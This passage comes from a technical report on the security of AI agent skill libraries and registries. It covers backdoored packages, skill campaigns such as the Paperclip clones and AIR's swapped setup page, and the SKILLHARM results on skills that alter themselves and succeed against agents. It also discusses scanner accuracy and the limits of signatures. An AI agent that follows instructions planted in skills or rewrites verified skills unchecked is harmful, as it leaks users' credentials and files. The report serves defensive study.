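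Tan spent almost 28 months building trust before the harmful release, and the backdoor then lasted 33 days.

*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examined 1,020 changes to the project, along with its mailing list and GitHub activity. Only eight of the changes were harmful. Most of Tan's own work was on documentation and translations, which earned credit without attracting close review. Tan also reviewed other people's code competently, answered questions and announced releases. Some of this looks suspicious in hindsight, such as Tan's habit of replacing the project's contact address with their own. But Przymus and Durieux conclude that Tan would have been hard to tell from a keen and skilled volunteer, and that treating every such volunteer as a suspect would drive away people small projects need.

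Part of the backdoor was only in the finished release packages, not in the public source code that most reviewers read. Release packages often differ from the source for legitimate reasons, so a difference alone would not have raised suspicion. The packages would also have passed a signature check because Tan had signed them, as Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirmed.

Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes finding the xz backdoor by accident, after noticing that remote logins used a lot of processing power and that a memory checker was reporting errors. In his measurements, a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. The harmful versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux. Przymus and Durieux found no evidence that anyone had used the backdoor.

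The memory errors could have exposed the attack 24 days earlier. But Tan was the maintainer who handled them, and could offer a plausible explanation and a version that stopped them. A warning is much less useful when it goes to the person who caused the problem. A self-evolving agent may have a milder version of this weakness when it investigates an odd result from one of its own skills.

Cleaning up was slow too. Collin had to review almost three years of changes, and published clean releases on 29 May 2024, two months after Freund's announcement. These two cases are also weak evidence of how long such attacks usually last, because nobody can count the undiscovered ones.

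### Who maintains an agent's skill

In an agent's library, the role that Tarr and Collin gave away can belong to several people or programs at once.

| Who can change what the skill does | How | Do the skill's files change? |
|---|---|---|
| The author on a public registry | Publishes a new version | Yes |
| The owner of a team's shared library | Edits the copy that everyone's agents read | Yes |
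| The model that revises skills | Rewrites the local copy after a task | Yes |
| The host of a web page that the skill has the agent read | Edits the page | No |

The author of a skill in a registry is the closest equivalent to a package maintainer. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) notes that an updated skill inherits the trust its earlier versions earned. Users often can't tell that a skill has been updated. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) looked at software engineering skills on several marketplaces and found that only ClawHub showed version information. Most of the ClawHub skills (969) had only one version. Twelve had more than 20, and one had 72, but some of these long histories were just repeated releases with no substantive changes, so a high version number doesn't show that a skill is being maintained.

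Some of the 969 may be new or finished, but others probably have authors who stopped maintaining them, as Tarr did. Li lists the takeover of abandoned repositories among the risks a skill marketplace needs to manage.

The owner of a shared library has more reach than most registry authors, since one edit can affect every agent in the team. Colleagues are easier to identify than strangers, but they may also check each other's changes less carefully. Tan's method of gaining control through helpful contributions would also work here, because someone who spends a year fixing typos and broken links in a team's skills is a natural choice to take over the library.

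The model that revises skills is the least familiar kind of maintainer. After making a first harmless change, Tan needed 14 months to gain the ability to add changes without Collin's approval. A self-evolving agent has that ability from its first day, and outsiders can influence what it writes without taking over an account. The agent also has no malicious intent that a careful colleague might notice. It may make a skill worse while trying to improve it, because it relied on false information.

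*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that once an agent loads a skill, the skill should stay fixed for the rest of the session. If the agent tried to edit it, a person would have to approve the change, and the system would record the decision along with fingerprints of the old and new contents. The edited version would count as a new skill and need to be verified before the next session. Without these requirements, an agent could rewrite a verified skill after loading it, and the skill would keep its "verified" label.

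This would stop the background review in Hermes from quietly changing a skill that someone has checked. It would also remove much of the convenience of a self-improving agent, since a person would have to look at each improvement. Li suggests the lighter measure of logging every time the agent adds, refines, merges, splits or prunes a skill, and auditing those operations automatically. A log wouldn't prevent a bad revision, but it would let someone see when the skill changed and restore the earlier version.

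### Clones that waited six days

A July 2026 campaign shows how a registry author can exploit the trust that a harmless version has earned. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructed the campaign from archived web pages and the attacker's public GitHub changes.

On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name very similar to that of the real makers of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied the whole Paperclip project into it. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, where one already showed 2,264 installs. They were still identical to the originals, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with their contents. The attacker added harmful code elsewhere in the project on 6 July and changed the skills themselves on 11 July. Agents that followed the new instructions would run a program that stole passwords and access keys.

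On the day they turned harmful, the skills were eighth on the registry's trending list, and six of them had 46,600 installs in total. They were trending again later that month. Zenity Labs noticed them late on 1 August and reported them. Within 12 hours, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, had removed the skills, 22 days after they turned harmful.

The same attacker also published two harmful packages on PyPI in July. Defenders caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. Those packages contained malware from the start, so a check at publication could detect it. The skills were harmless at first, and a check on 5 July would have been right to pass them. This doesn't explain why they lasted three weeks after the change, when a second check could have caught them. PyPI may have more people watching it.

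By August the skills showed more than 1.7 million installs in total. Zenity Labs does not know how many people the attack affected. The same user can be counted many times in the total, because it combines installs of several related skills, many of which referred to one another. It also includes installs from before 11 July, when the skills were still clean.

Removing the listings also left existing copies in place. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* pointed out that users have to delete these themselves, and Zenity Labs warned that copied instructions might remain in other repositories. A self-evolving agent might also have copied the instructions into new skills.

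### A page that changed after review

In June 2026 the security company AIR showed that a skill can turn harmful without an update. Its demonstration skill, brand-landingpage, offered to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. According to The Hacker News (2026), the maintainers of a collection of 156 skills accepted it after a few days. The collection had about 36,000 GitHub stars, which served as a kind of recommendation for the new skill. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram to people in marketing, sales and design.

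The skill referred agents to an outside web page for setup instructions. AIR controlled this page, which at first led to the genuine Stitch documentation. Once the skill had spread, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a real attacker could have used the same access to read files or reach a company's internal systems.

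AIR counted about 26,000 agents that ran the script, including some on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed the number, and AIR had a reason to want a large one, since it was launching its own managed marketplace for skills. The method would be a problem even if it had reached only a few hundred agents. The Hacker News notes that real attackers had used similar methods for months.

Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, emphasises that the skill contained no malicious code of its own. Its files were the same before and after the attack, which makes this case harder to prevent than Zenity's. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends tying a user's trust to the exact contents of a skill at installation, so that after any change the user must decide again whether to trust it. This would have protected people who installed the Paperclip clones in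 their first week, but not AIR's users, because the contents they approved never changed.

The approval could also cover the linked page, but legitimate documentation changes often, and users would soon approve changes without reading them. A reviewer could instead save a copy of the page inside the skill. The outside maintainer could then no longer change the instructions the agent reads, but the copy would slowly go out of date. For a short setup guide, this tradeoff seems worthwhile.

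An agent can easily create this kind of dependency for itself. Suppose `deploy-k8s` includes an instruction to check the current installation guide at a web address before deploying. Most programmers would consider this good practice, since it keeps the agent from relying on old commands. It also lets whoever controls that address change what the agent does, including anyone who buys it after the owner stops paying for it. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic's documentation warns about skills that fetch outside pages, because the pages can change after someone has vetted the skill.

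### Skills altered during a harmless run

A skill can also change its own files the first time an agent uses it. In *SKILLHARM*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would notice. They built 192 attacks around 12 pairs of tasks, with both tasks in a pair using the same skill. During the first task, the skill did no visible harm but altered its folder. The researchers then copied the altered folder into a fresh environment and gave the agent the second task. They counted an attack as successful only if the intended harm, such as a leaked or damaged file, had occurred by the end.

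They ran the attacks on eight combinations of model and agent program. The third column of the table counts only cases in which the agent used the file carrying the attack.

| Agent program and model | Attacks that succeeded | Success when the agent used the file | Explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 69.3% | 77.4% | 1.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 65.6% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 70.2% | 2.1% |
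| OpenCode, Qwen-3.6 27B | 51.6% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 45.8% | 61.4% | 0.5% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.2 | 42.4% | 58.8% | 3.6% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 32.8% | 58.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 9.4% | 41.5% | 14.1% |

Opus 4.7 did much better than the others, mostly because it seldom used the file. Dividing the second column by the third suggests that it used the file in about 23% of cases, compared with about 90% for GPT-5.4. When Opus 4.7 did use the file, two in five attacks succeeded. An agent that starts using its skills more could therefore become less safe even if its judgement doesn't change.

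Ning and colleagues also tested 687 attacks in which the skill was harmful from the beginning. Agents refused these more often than the self-altering skills. Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.3% of them, compared with 2.1% for self-altering skills, and Kimi K2.6 refused 20.0%, compared with zero. Ning and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the delay between the change and the harm. During the first task, the agent sees only a small change to some files, and the harm comes in a later session, when the agent can no longer see the first one.

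In 37.9% of the successful attacks on self-altering skills, averaged over six agents, the agent also completed the user's task, so users would often have had no reason to suspect anything. Adding a warning about malicious skills to the agents' standing instructions helped some of them, but nearly all still failed more than 70% of the time on a subset of attacks that Ning and colleagues had chosen for their high success rates. Scanners were not a general solution either, flagging between 5.2% and 68.8% of the self-altering skills, depending on the scanner and the model behind it.

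The success rates come from a narrow set of tests. The 192 attacks all altered the skill in the same way and shared 12 pairs of tasks from a benchmark focused on coding and data processing. Ning and colleagues also screened candidate attacks on two of the agents they later tested, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, to remove attacks that could not work at all. This may have raised the success rates for those two agents. Because every skill in the study came from an attacker, the results don't show how often an agent's own revisions go wrong in this way without one.

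An admission review can miss a skill that alters its own files during one task and causes harm in the next. If a reviewer runs a new skill on one task in a temporary environment, checks the result and then deletes the environment, the altered files are deleted too. The reviewer would see a successful task and approve the skill. Comparing the skill's folder before and after the run would expose the change without waiting for the second task. This works well for an installed skill, which has little reason to rewrite itself, but less well in a library where the agent revises skills all the time, because the harmful change would be one of many.

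Testing skills one at a time can also miss harm that arises only in combination. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) explains that skills that are harmless or nearly so by themselves can cause harm when they run together.

### Why testing before approval is weak

Even without an attacker, it takes a surprising number of tests to find a rare failure. Suppose a tool fails on a share p of the inputs that it will meet in use, and a tester picks n of those inputs at random. Each test misses the problem with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n tests miss it is

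(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the tool fails on one input in 1,000, 100 tests will all pass about 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Share of inputs on which the tool fails | Chance that 100 tests all pass | Tests needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 299 |
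| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 29,956 |

LATM ran three tests on each new tool. If a tool fails on one input in 100, three tests would miss the failure about 97% of the time. A popular tool may run far more often in use than in testing. Over 10,000 runs, a tool that fails once in 1,000 would fail about ten times.

A clean set of tests should therefore change a reviewer's mind very little. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of the skills waiting for approval are harmful, that each harmful skill misbehaves on one input in 1,000, and that good skills always pass. After 100 clean tests, the probability that a given skill is harmful is

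(0.01 × 0.905) / (0.01 × 0.905 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0091.

The risk has fallen from 1% to 0.91%, so the tests provide almost no evidence about rare behaviour. They may still be worth running because they find ordinary bugs, which tend to affect many more inputs.

All of this assumes that the tester draws inputs at random from the same mix that the tool will receive later, and that the tool stays the same. An honest mistake may roughly fit these assumptions, but a deliberate trigger doesn't, because the attacker can choose a condition that a tester is unlikely to reproduce. In event-stream, the condition was a single company's development set-up, so even a million tests on other companies' computers would all have passed. The xz backdoor was built for particular kinds of Linux system. The self-altering skills caused harm only on a second task, and AIR's skill became harmful only after AIR changed a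 page on its own website.

Testers can run a skill twice in a row, try it on different machines and with different dates, and test it again whenever its files or linked pages change. Each of these catches some kinds of dormant behaviour, and running a skill twice could have exposed many of the attacks in SkillHarm. But testers have to guess which conditions might trigger the harmful behaviour. If the tests never include the right condition, they will miss the problem no matter how many are run.

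## How common malicious skills are and what scanners catch

Test runs miss many harmful skills, so registries and companies also use *scanners*, programs that examine a skill's files and flag anything suspicious. The chance that a flagged skill is malicious depends partly on how common malicious skills are. Published estimates range from 0.16% to about 20% of skills.

### Malicious or only vulnerable

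Much of this range comes from counting different things. A *malicious* skill is one whose author meant it to do harm. A *vulnerable* skill has a weakness that someone else could exploit, though its author may have meant well.

Two audits of the same registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, show how much the measured rate depends on the definition used. Both registries list skills from public GitHub repositories without a mandatory security review. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Agent Skills in the Wild*, 2026) collected 42,447 skills from them in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills, and those whose repositories had disappeared. An automated system then examined the remaining 31,132 and found at least one vulnerability in 8,126 (26.1%).

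About half of the flagged skills (12.8% of the total) had only low-severity problems, such as dependencies without a fixed version. Another 8.1% had medium-severity patterns, and 5.2% had high-severity ones, which the researchers describe as likely malicious. But the system assigned severity by the type of pattern, without assessing the skill author's intent. When the researchers read the 87 riskiest skills themselves, they found clear signs of malicious intent in only 23.

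In January 2026 an overlapping team crawled the same registries again, looking only for deliberate attacks (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User*). They searched 98,380 skills for 14 suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate for up to a minute in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys. Two researchers then reviewed by hand the 762 that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The earlier audit's "likely malicious" share was more than 30 times as high.

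The 0.16% figure is a minimum. The researchers also read 413 of the candidates they had not confirmed, and judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers that the one-minute test had not set off. Counting that share of all unconfirmed candidates as malicious would add about 3,850 skills and raise the rate to about 4%. That is probably far too high, because code that waits for some condition isn't necessarily malicious, but it shows how much the result depends on the test conditions.

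One publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills by imitating well-known brands. Without that publisher, the rate of malicious skills would be about 0.07%.

### ClawHub in early 2026

ClawHub, the registry for an AI agent called OpenClaw, had a much higher rate of malicious skills. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk (2026, technical report) scanned all 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted by 3 February 2026 and confirmed by hand that 76 of them (1.9%) were malicious.

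One reason for the higher rate is that the sample included skills that ClawHub had already removed. The two GitHub-based audits could include only skills that were still available, so they would have missed malicious ones removed earlier. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also counted copies of the same skill separately if they had different names or authors, and one attacker had uploaded more than 40 similar skills.

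Even so, 76 is probably a large undercount, because the team did not have time to review every flagged skill. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), from the malware-checking service VirusTotal, reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills the day before the team's cut-off date. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March report from the technology company Cisco that a single campaign, ClawHavoc, had planted more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry. In a registry of about 4,000 skills, one attacker with an automated uploader can quickly raise the malicious share tenfold. The same 800 skills would be less than 1% of the 98,380 in the GitHub-based audit.

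Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also published two broader figures that could be mistaken for rates of malicious skills. They found critical-level issues in 534 skills (13.4%) and issues in 1,467 (36.8%), but their wording leaves it unclear whether the second figure includes the critical issues or only lesser ones. Many of the lesser issues are risks that come with a skill's purpose. For example, a skill that summarises web pages has to read text written by strangers, and 17.7% of ClawHub skills handled outside content of this kind. The 36.8% therefore measures exposure to attack, and many of these skills may contain no mistake to fix.

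### Larger samples

Two bigger audits found rates between those of the GitHub-based registries and ClawHub. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries and flagged 620, and a manual review confirmed 400 of those as malicious. The security company ESET examined about 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026. It classed about 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

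| Audit | Sample | Malicious | Broader count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills from two registries, December 2025 | No separate total | 26.1% vulnerable |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 from the same two registries, January 2026 | 157 (0.16%) | 4.4% matched a suspicious pattern |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 ever hosted on ClawHub, to 3 February 2026 | 76 (1.9%) | 36.8% with an issue |
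| *MalSkills* | 150,108 from seven registries | 400 (0.27%) | 0.41% flagged |
| ESET, according to Expert Insights | About 900,000, first half of 2026 | Over 3,000 (0.33%) | 2.8% suspicious |

The three largest samples put the rate at roughly two to three malicious skills per thousand. These estimates may not be fully independent, because different registries can list the same GitHub repository. They also count listings without considering how often people install each one, so a user who picks only popular skills may face a lower risk. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. But popularity is not reliable protection, since Paperclip clones were on the same registry's trending list a few months later.

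VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on another large collection, 35,878 submitted skills. Submissions are useful for studying how attackers try to disguise malicious skills, but they don't show how common malicious skills are in any registry. People may submit a skill because they already suspect it, or a registry may submit everything it publishes, and the malicious share would be very different in the two cases.

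### What scanners read

Scanners differ mainly in which parts of a skill they read and how much of the meaning they take into account.

- A *name list* compares the names of skills, and sometimes of the code they load, with names already known to be harmful. It ignores what the skill does.
- *Code rules* search the text of a program for risky patterns, such as a command that downloads a file and runs it. Some tools apply similar rules to written instructions.
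- A *classifier* is a model trained to sort text into categories, such as safe and unsafe.
- An *AI judge* is a general-purpose language model that reads the instructions and code together and decides whether the skill looks harmful.

Scanners that read only code miss most of the evidence. *Do Not Mention This to the User* found 632 security problems in the 157 malicious skills, with 84.2% in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in executable code. It also found that 115 of the skills had behaviour nobody could have inferred from their public descriptions. Comparing a skill's description with its behaviour is therefore a promising check. *Agent Skill Security* proposes having a language model do this before a skill is admitted, alongside fixed rules.

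AI judges can do this comparison, but they are not fully consistent. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the final decision on each flagged skill. Across three runs on the same skills, it gave identical verdicts in 94.5% of cases. Agreement fell to 91.0% when the researchers reworded the prompt.

Scanners' reported accuracy can also be inflated. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills. But they found those skills by reviewing what the detectors flagged, so the test excluded any skill that all the detectors missed. Collections of real attacks can also lack variety. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 (86.3%) used the same delivery method. A scanner that recognised only that method would score well on the collection but might miss almost all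 other attacks. *MalSkillBench* therefore adds generated examples of other attacks and reports results for the two groups separately.

### Four detectors on the same skills

*EVOMAL*, the study of harmful code spreading through a skill library, compares four detectors: a name list, the code scanner Bandit, the unsafe-content classifier Llama Guard 3, and the prompt-injection classifier Prompt Guard. Wu and colleagues ran them first on the starting library of eight planted skills and 232 ordinary ones, then on skills that the agents had written, some of which contained copies of the harmful code.

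| Detector | Planted skills caught | False alarms on ordinary library skills | Agent-written copies caught | False alarms on agents' clean skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name list | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Code scanner | 100% | 8% | 85% | 19% |
| Safety classifier | 25% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Injection classifier | 100% | 47% | 11% | 43% |

The name list failed because the harmful skills had ordinary names. Even a list of every planted skill's name caught none of the 275 harmful copies, because the agents had renamed the copies.

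The injection classifier caught all eight planted skills but also flagged nearly half of the ordinary ones. Among agent-written skills, it flagged clean ones about four times as often as harmful ones.

The code scanner did best on both groups, but its catch rates depended on a single recognisable feature of the harmful code. Its 85% rate therefore applies only to one particular attack. The 100% and 25% figures are also very uncertain because they are based on only eight planted skills.

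### Malicious skills that passed a scan

Several registries scan their skills, but some malicious ones still get through. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on three registries that advertise security checks. ClawHub added two scanning systems after the attacks of February 2026, but between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills there that the scanners had not blocked.

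In a more recent case, fake "improved" versions of popular coding skills install a program that steals passwords from Windows computers. According to Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, the campaign began in July 2026, and one of the skills was still on skills.sh in November with passes from three security scans. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) found the harmful files in 487 public repositories on 26 November, 413 of them copies that GitHub users had made of other repositories. Constantin reported that AIR, which discovered the campaign, had got its own demonstration skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA in June.

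These cases prove that the scanners miss some attacks, but not what share they miss. Calculating that share would require a registry to publish how many malicious skills it blocked, and someone to search the skills that passed for the ones it missed.

### Why most flags can be false

Even a scanner that never misses can produce mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Let p be the share of skills that are malicious, c the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches, and f the share of good skills that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are real is

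pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a scanner catches every malicious skill, so c = 1, and wrongly flags 8% of the good ones. The table shows what would happen if it scanned 100,000 skills.

| | If 0.16% are malicious | If 1.9% are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills flagged | 160 | 1,900 |
| Good skills flagged | 7,987 | 7,848 |
| Share of flags that are real | 2.0% | 19.5% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between the two columns. A flag is about ten times as likely to be correct in the second column because more of the skills are malicious.

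The inputs come from different samples, so neither column can be used to predict how a particular scanner would perform. The 8% is the code scanner's false alarm rate on 232 ordinary skills in *EVOMAL*, which were small pieces of executable code. The 0.16% comes from two registries of skill folders, and the 1.9% comes from ClawHub. The calculation also assumes perfect detection, which is generous.

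One real test gave a similar result, though. Cisco's Skill Scanner rated 10.7% of the skills in the 98,380-skill audit as critical. Even if all 157 confirmed malicious skills were among them, only about 1.5% of those flags would be correct, and the study's own estimate is 1.1% or less. The scanner used fixed patterns and often flagged harmless text, such as example commands in documentation, made-up passwords in test files, and routine clean-up commands.

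If 0.16% of skills are malicious, a scanner's false alarm rate must also be about 0.16% for half of its flags to be real. That is one-fiftieth of the 8% in the example. *MalSkills* shows that this is possible. Its 220 unconfirmed flags were 0.15% of the skills it scanned, and about 65% of its flags were real. However, a scanner can keep its false alarms low by flagging fewer skills, which can make it miss more attacks. Nobody reviewed the roughly 149,500 skills that *MalSkills* did not flag, so the number of attacks it missed is unknown.

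*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a small team's scan of 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files with NVIDIA's SkillSpector. The scan produced 276 high or critical findings, not counting 5,174 from one rule that reacted to bundled npm code. The team read all 276 and found nothing malicious. Seven accurately described risky settings or instructions, and the other 269 were false alarms. Some of the flagged skills quoted a typical prompt injection only to warn the agent against obeying it.

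The same scanner, SkillSpector, raised a high or critical finding on nine of the ten harmful skills that Alfred and Bob made as a test. But blocking installations at that threshold would also have stopped 41 of the 107 harmless items. They decided to treat a block as a request for human review, which seems sensible for a collection of this size. At the same false-alarm rate, people would have to review about 38,000 skills in a registry of 100,000.

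They had switched off SkillSpector's optional language model, which might have removed some of the false alarms. When *Agent Skills in the Wild* added a language model to its scanner, the share of correct flags on 200 hand-labelled skills rose from 71.4% to 86.7%, but the share of vulnerable skills caught fell from 91.2% to 82.5%.

### Scanning a self-written library

None of these audits covers a library that an agent wrote for itself. Alfred and Bob's scan comes closest because it included 30 of their own skills, but they don't report whether people or agents wrote those skills. The share of harmful skills in self-written libraries is therefore unknown. Registry rates are a poor substitute because registries attract strangers who upload malware on purpose, while an agent's own library is more likely to contain careless code and bad lessons, along with whatever the agent has copied from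 outside.

The *EVOMAL* rates for agent-written skills give a rough estimate of the work involved. In a library of 1,000 such skills, 20 of them containing copied harmful code, the code scanner would flag 17 of the 20 and about 186 clean ones. Only about one in 12 flagged skills would be harmful. Reviewers in *Agent Skills in the Wild* spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill, so reading all 203 flagged skills would take about 50 to 100 hours and still leave the three harmful skills that the scanner missed in the library.

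The owner of a self-written library also lacks some clues that a registry provides. The publisher of the 85 brand imitations put the same 26 lines in every skill, so finding one could lead an investigator to the rest. In a self-written library, the same agent writes every skill and reuses its own phrasing and helper code, so similarity between two skills is much weaker evidence and the publisher's name is no evidence.

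A scan can still find specific weaknesses, such as a password stored in a file or an unpinned dependency. In Alfred and Bob's case, it correctly flagged two older skills that contained instructions for the agent to read a credentials file directly. Such problems matter even when nobody intended harm, and the owner can fix them without knowing how they got there.

But a scanner is unlikely to recognise a bad lesson, such as the rule in `deploy-k8s` to skip the tests, or a tool that suits one kind of data but not another, such as `identify_pii_columns`. An AI judge could flag both, but it would need their task records to determine whether they are faulty.

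## What signatures and provenance records can prove

Signatures and provenance records let a user check where a skill came from and whether anyone has changed it, while scanners search its contents for signs of harm. In 2026 attackers published malicious packages that passed signature and provenance checks. The records were often accurate, but people had treated them as evidence that the packages were safe.

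### What each control establishes

Package registries and their users rely on six main controls.

| Control | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one that gave the expected hash | Whether the expected hash came from a reliable place |
| Signature | Someone with a particular private key signed these exact contents | Whether the right person had the key, and whether the contents are safe |
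| Public signature log | The signature is on public record, with the signer's identity and the time | Whether anyone is watching the log |
| Build attestation | A named build process made the file from named source code | Whether the source or the build contained anything harmful |
| Trusted publishing | The release came from a process that the maintainer had approved | Whether an attacker had got into that process |
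| Pinning | The user keeps getting the same version | Whether that version was good to begin with |

SHA-256, a common way of computing a hash, reduces a file of any length to 256 bits. Changing one character gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If a user recorded the hash of the `k8s` skill after reviewing it, a match today means the files are still the ones they reviewed. A match means much less if the expected hash comes from the same web page as the download, because an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. A hash also doesn't cover anything outside the files, such as the web page that AIR changed.

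To sign a file, the signer uses a private key, which stays secret, and gives out a matching public key. The user's software then runs a check of the form

Verify(public key, file, signature),

which succeeds only if the matching private key produced the signature for that exact file. Jia Tan's backdoored xz releases passed this check.

Private keys are hard to keep safe for years. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids the need for a long-lived key:

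1. The signer proves their identity by logging in to an existing account, such as one on GitHub. An automated release process can identify itself in a similar way.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key and expires after about ten minutes.
3. The signer signs the file and throws the private key away.
4. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

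The log is a tree of hashes. With four entries, e₁ to e₄, the hash at the top is

root = H(H(H(e₁), H(e₂)), H(H(e₃), H(e₄))).

Altering any entry would change the root that other people have already seen. To confirm that e₃ is in the log, a user needs only the root, H(e₄), and the combined hash of e₁ and e₂. The number of hashes needed besides the root grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so checking an entry in a log of a billion takes about 30. A package's owner can watch the log for signatures they did not make, but will learn of one only after it exists.

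A build attestation covers the step between source code and the finished package, where part of the xz backdoor was hidden. In *in-toto*, a system for recording these steps, whoever carries out a step signs a list of the files that went in and the files that came out, with their hashes. If Iₖ is the set of files entering step k and Oₖ is the set leaving it, then in the simplest case the user's software checks that

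Iₖ₊₁ ⊆ Oₖ,

so that nobody can slip in an extra file between steps. It also checks that the right person or program signed each list.

SLSA grades how far a user can rely on a provenance record. At build level 1, a record exists, but someone could have made it up. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3, the service also keeps builds from interfering with one another and keeps the signing key away from the project's build steps. All three levels cover only the build, so malicious source code can pass through a level 3 build and get a correct record.

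Trusted publishing deals with stolen passwords and tokens. On 11 July 2026 an attacker stole the npm token for jscrambler, a tool for protecting JavaScript code, and used it to publish malicious versions, according to Fortuna's *Security Incident Postmortem*. The company noticed within seconds. Trusted publishing leaves no lasting token to steal. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and which *workflow*, an automated release script, may publish the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a credential that expires within minutes.

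PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023 and npm in 2025. Packages that use it on npm also get a build attestation automatically (GitHub, 2025). Other ecosystems are still catching up. Swift's package manager supported only long-lived credentials when *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM* (Braden, 2026) proposed adding the method on 30 November.

Publishing only through an approved workflow might not have protected jscrambler. The attacker could already change the project's repository, and someone with that access may be able to publish through the workflow. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, considers manual publishing with a strong login the most secure choice for many projects, though it is slower for large teams.

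Pinning protects a user only if the pin points to something that can't change. JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings* warns that version labels in a repository can later be moved to different code. JFrog sells a registry for agent plugins, but its warning is correct. A pin also needs to cover dependencies, since people who had pinned event-stream could still receive the harmful flatmap-stream. Pinning blocks security fixes as well as attacks.

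### Malicious packages with valid attestations

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in six minutes. One of the packages had 12.7 million weekly downloads. According to Patch Day Alert's *The malware was signed. The signature was real. The package was poison*, every version had a valid attestation that TanStack's own workflow had built it from the repository's main branch, which holds the official code. The attestations were accurate because the attacker's code was running inside that workflow.

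The attacker did not need to compromise TanStack's npm credentials directly, according to the project's own account, reported in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). An outside researcher noticed the attack within 20 minutes, according to AppSec Santa (2026). Anyone who had pinned an earlier version was safe until they updated, but people who installed the new versions got no warning from the signature and attestation.

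Part of the attack relied on tampering with a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse. SLSA's level 3 requires build services to prevent one build from tampering with a cache that another build uses, so a user who insisted on that level would have had a reason to reject the packages if the grading was accurate. In June GitHub restricted less trusted workflows' ability to change shared caches.

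Three weeks later, a similar attack put a worm in more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages. The packages had valid attestations, and npm accepted them through trusted publishing. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, traces the failure to a setting that approved a workflow by its file name on any branch of the repository. The attestations correctly recorded that the releases came from a short-lived branch, but nobody checked the branch. A rule that accepted releases only from the main branch would have blocked the Red Hat packages but not TanStack's.

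*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September the security company CloudSEK linked another campaign, GHAPPIER, to a compromised npm package with valid provenance.

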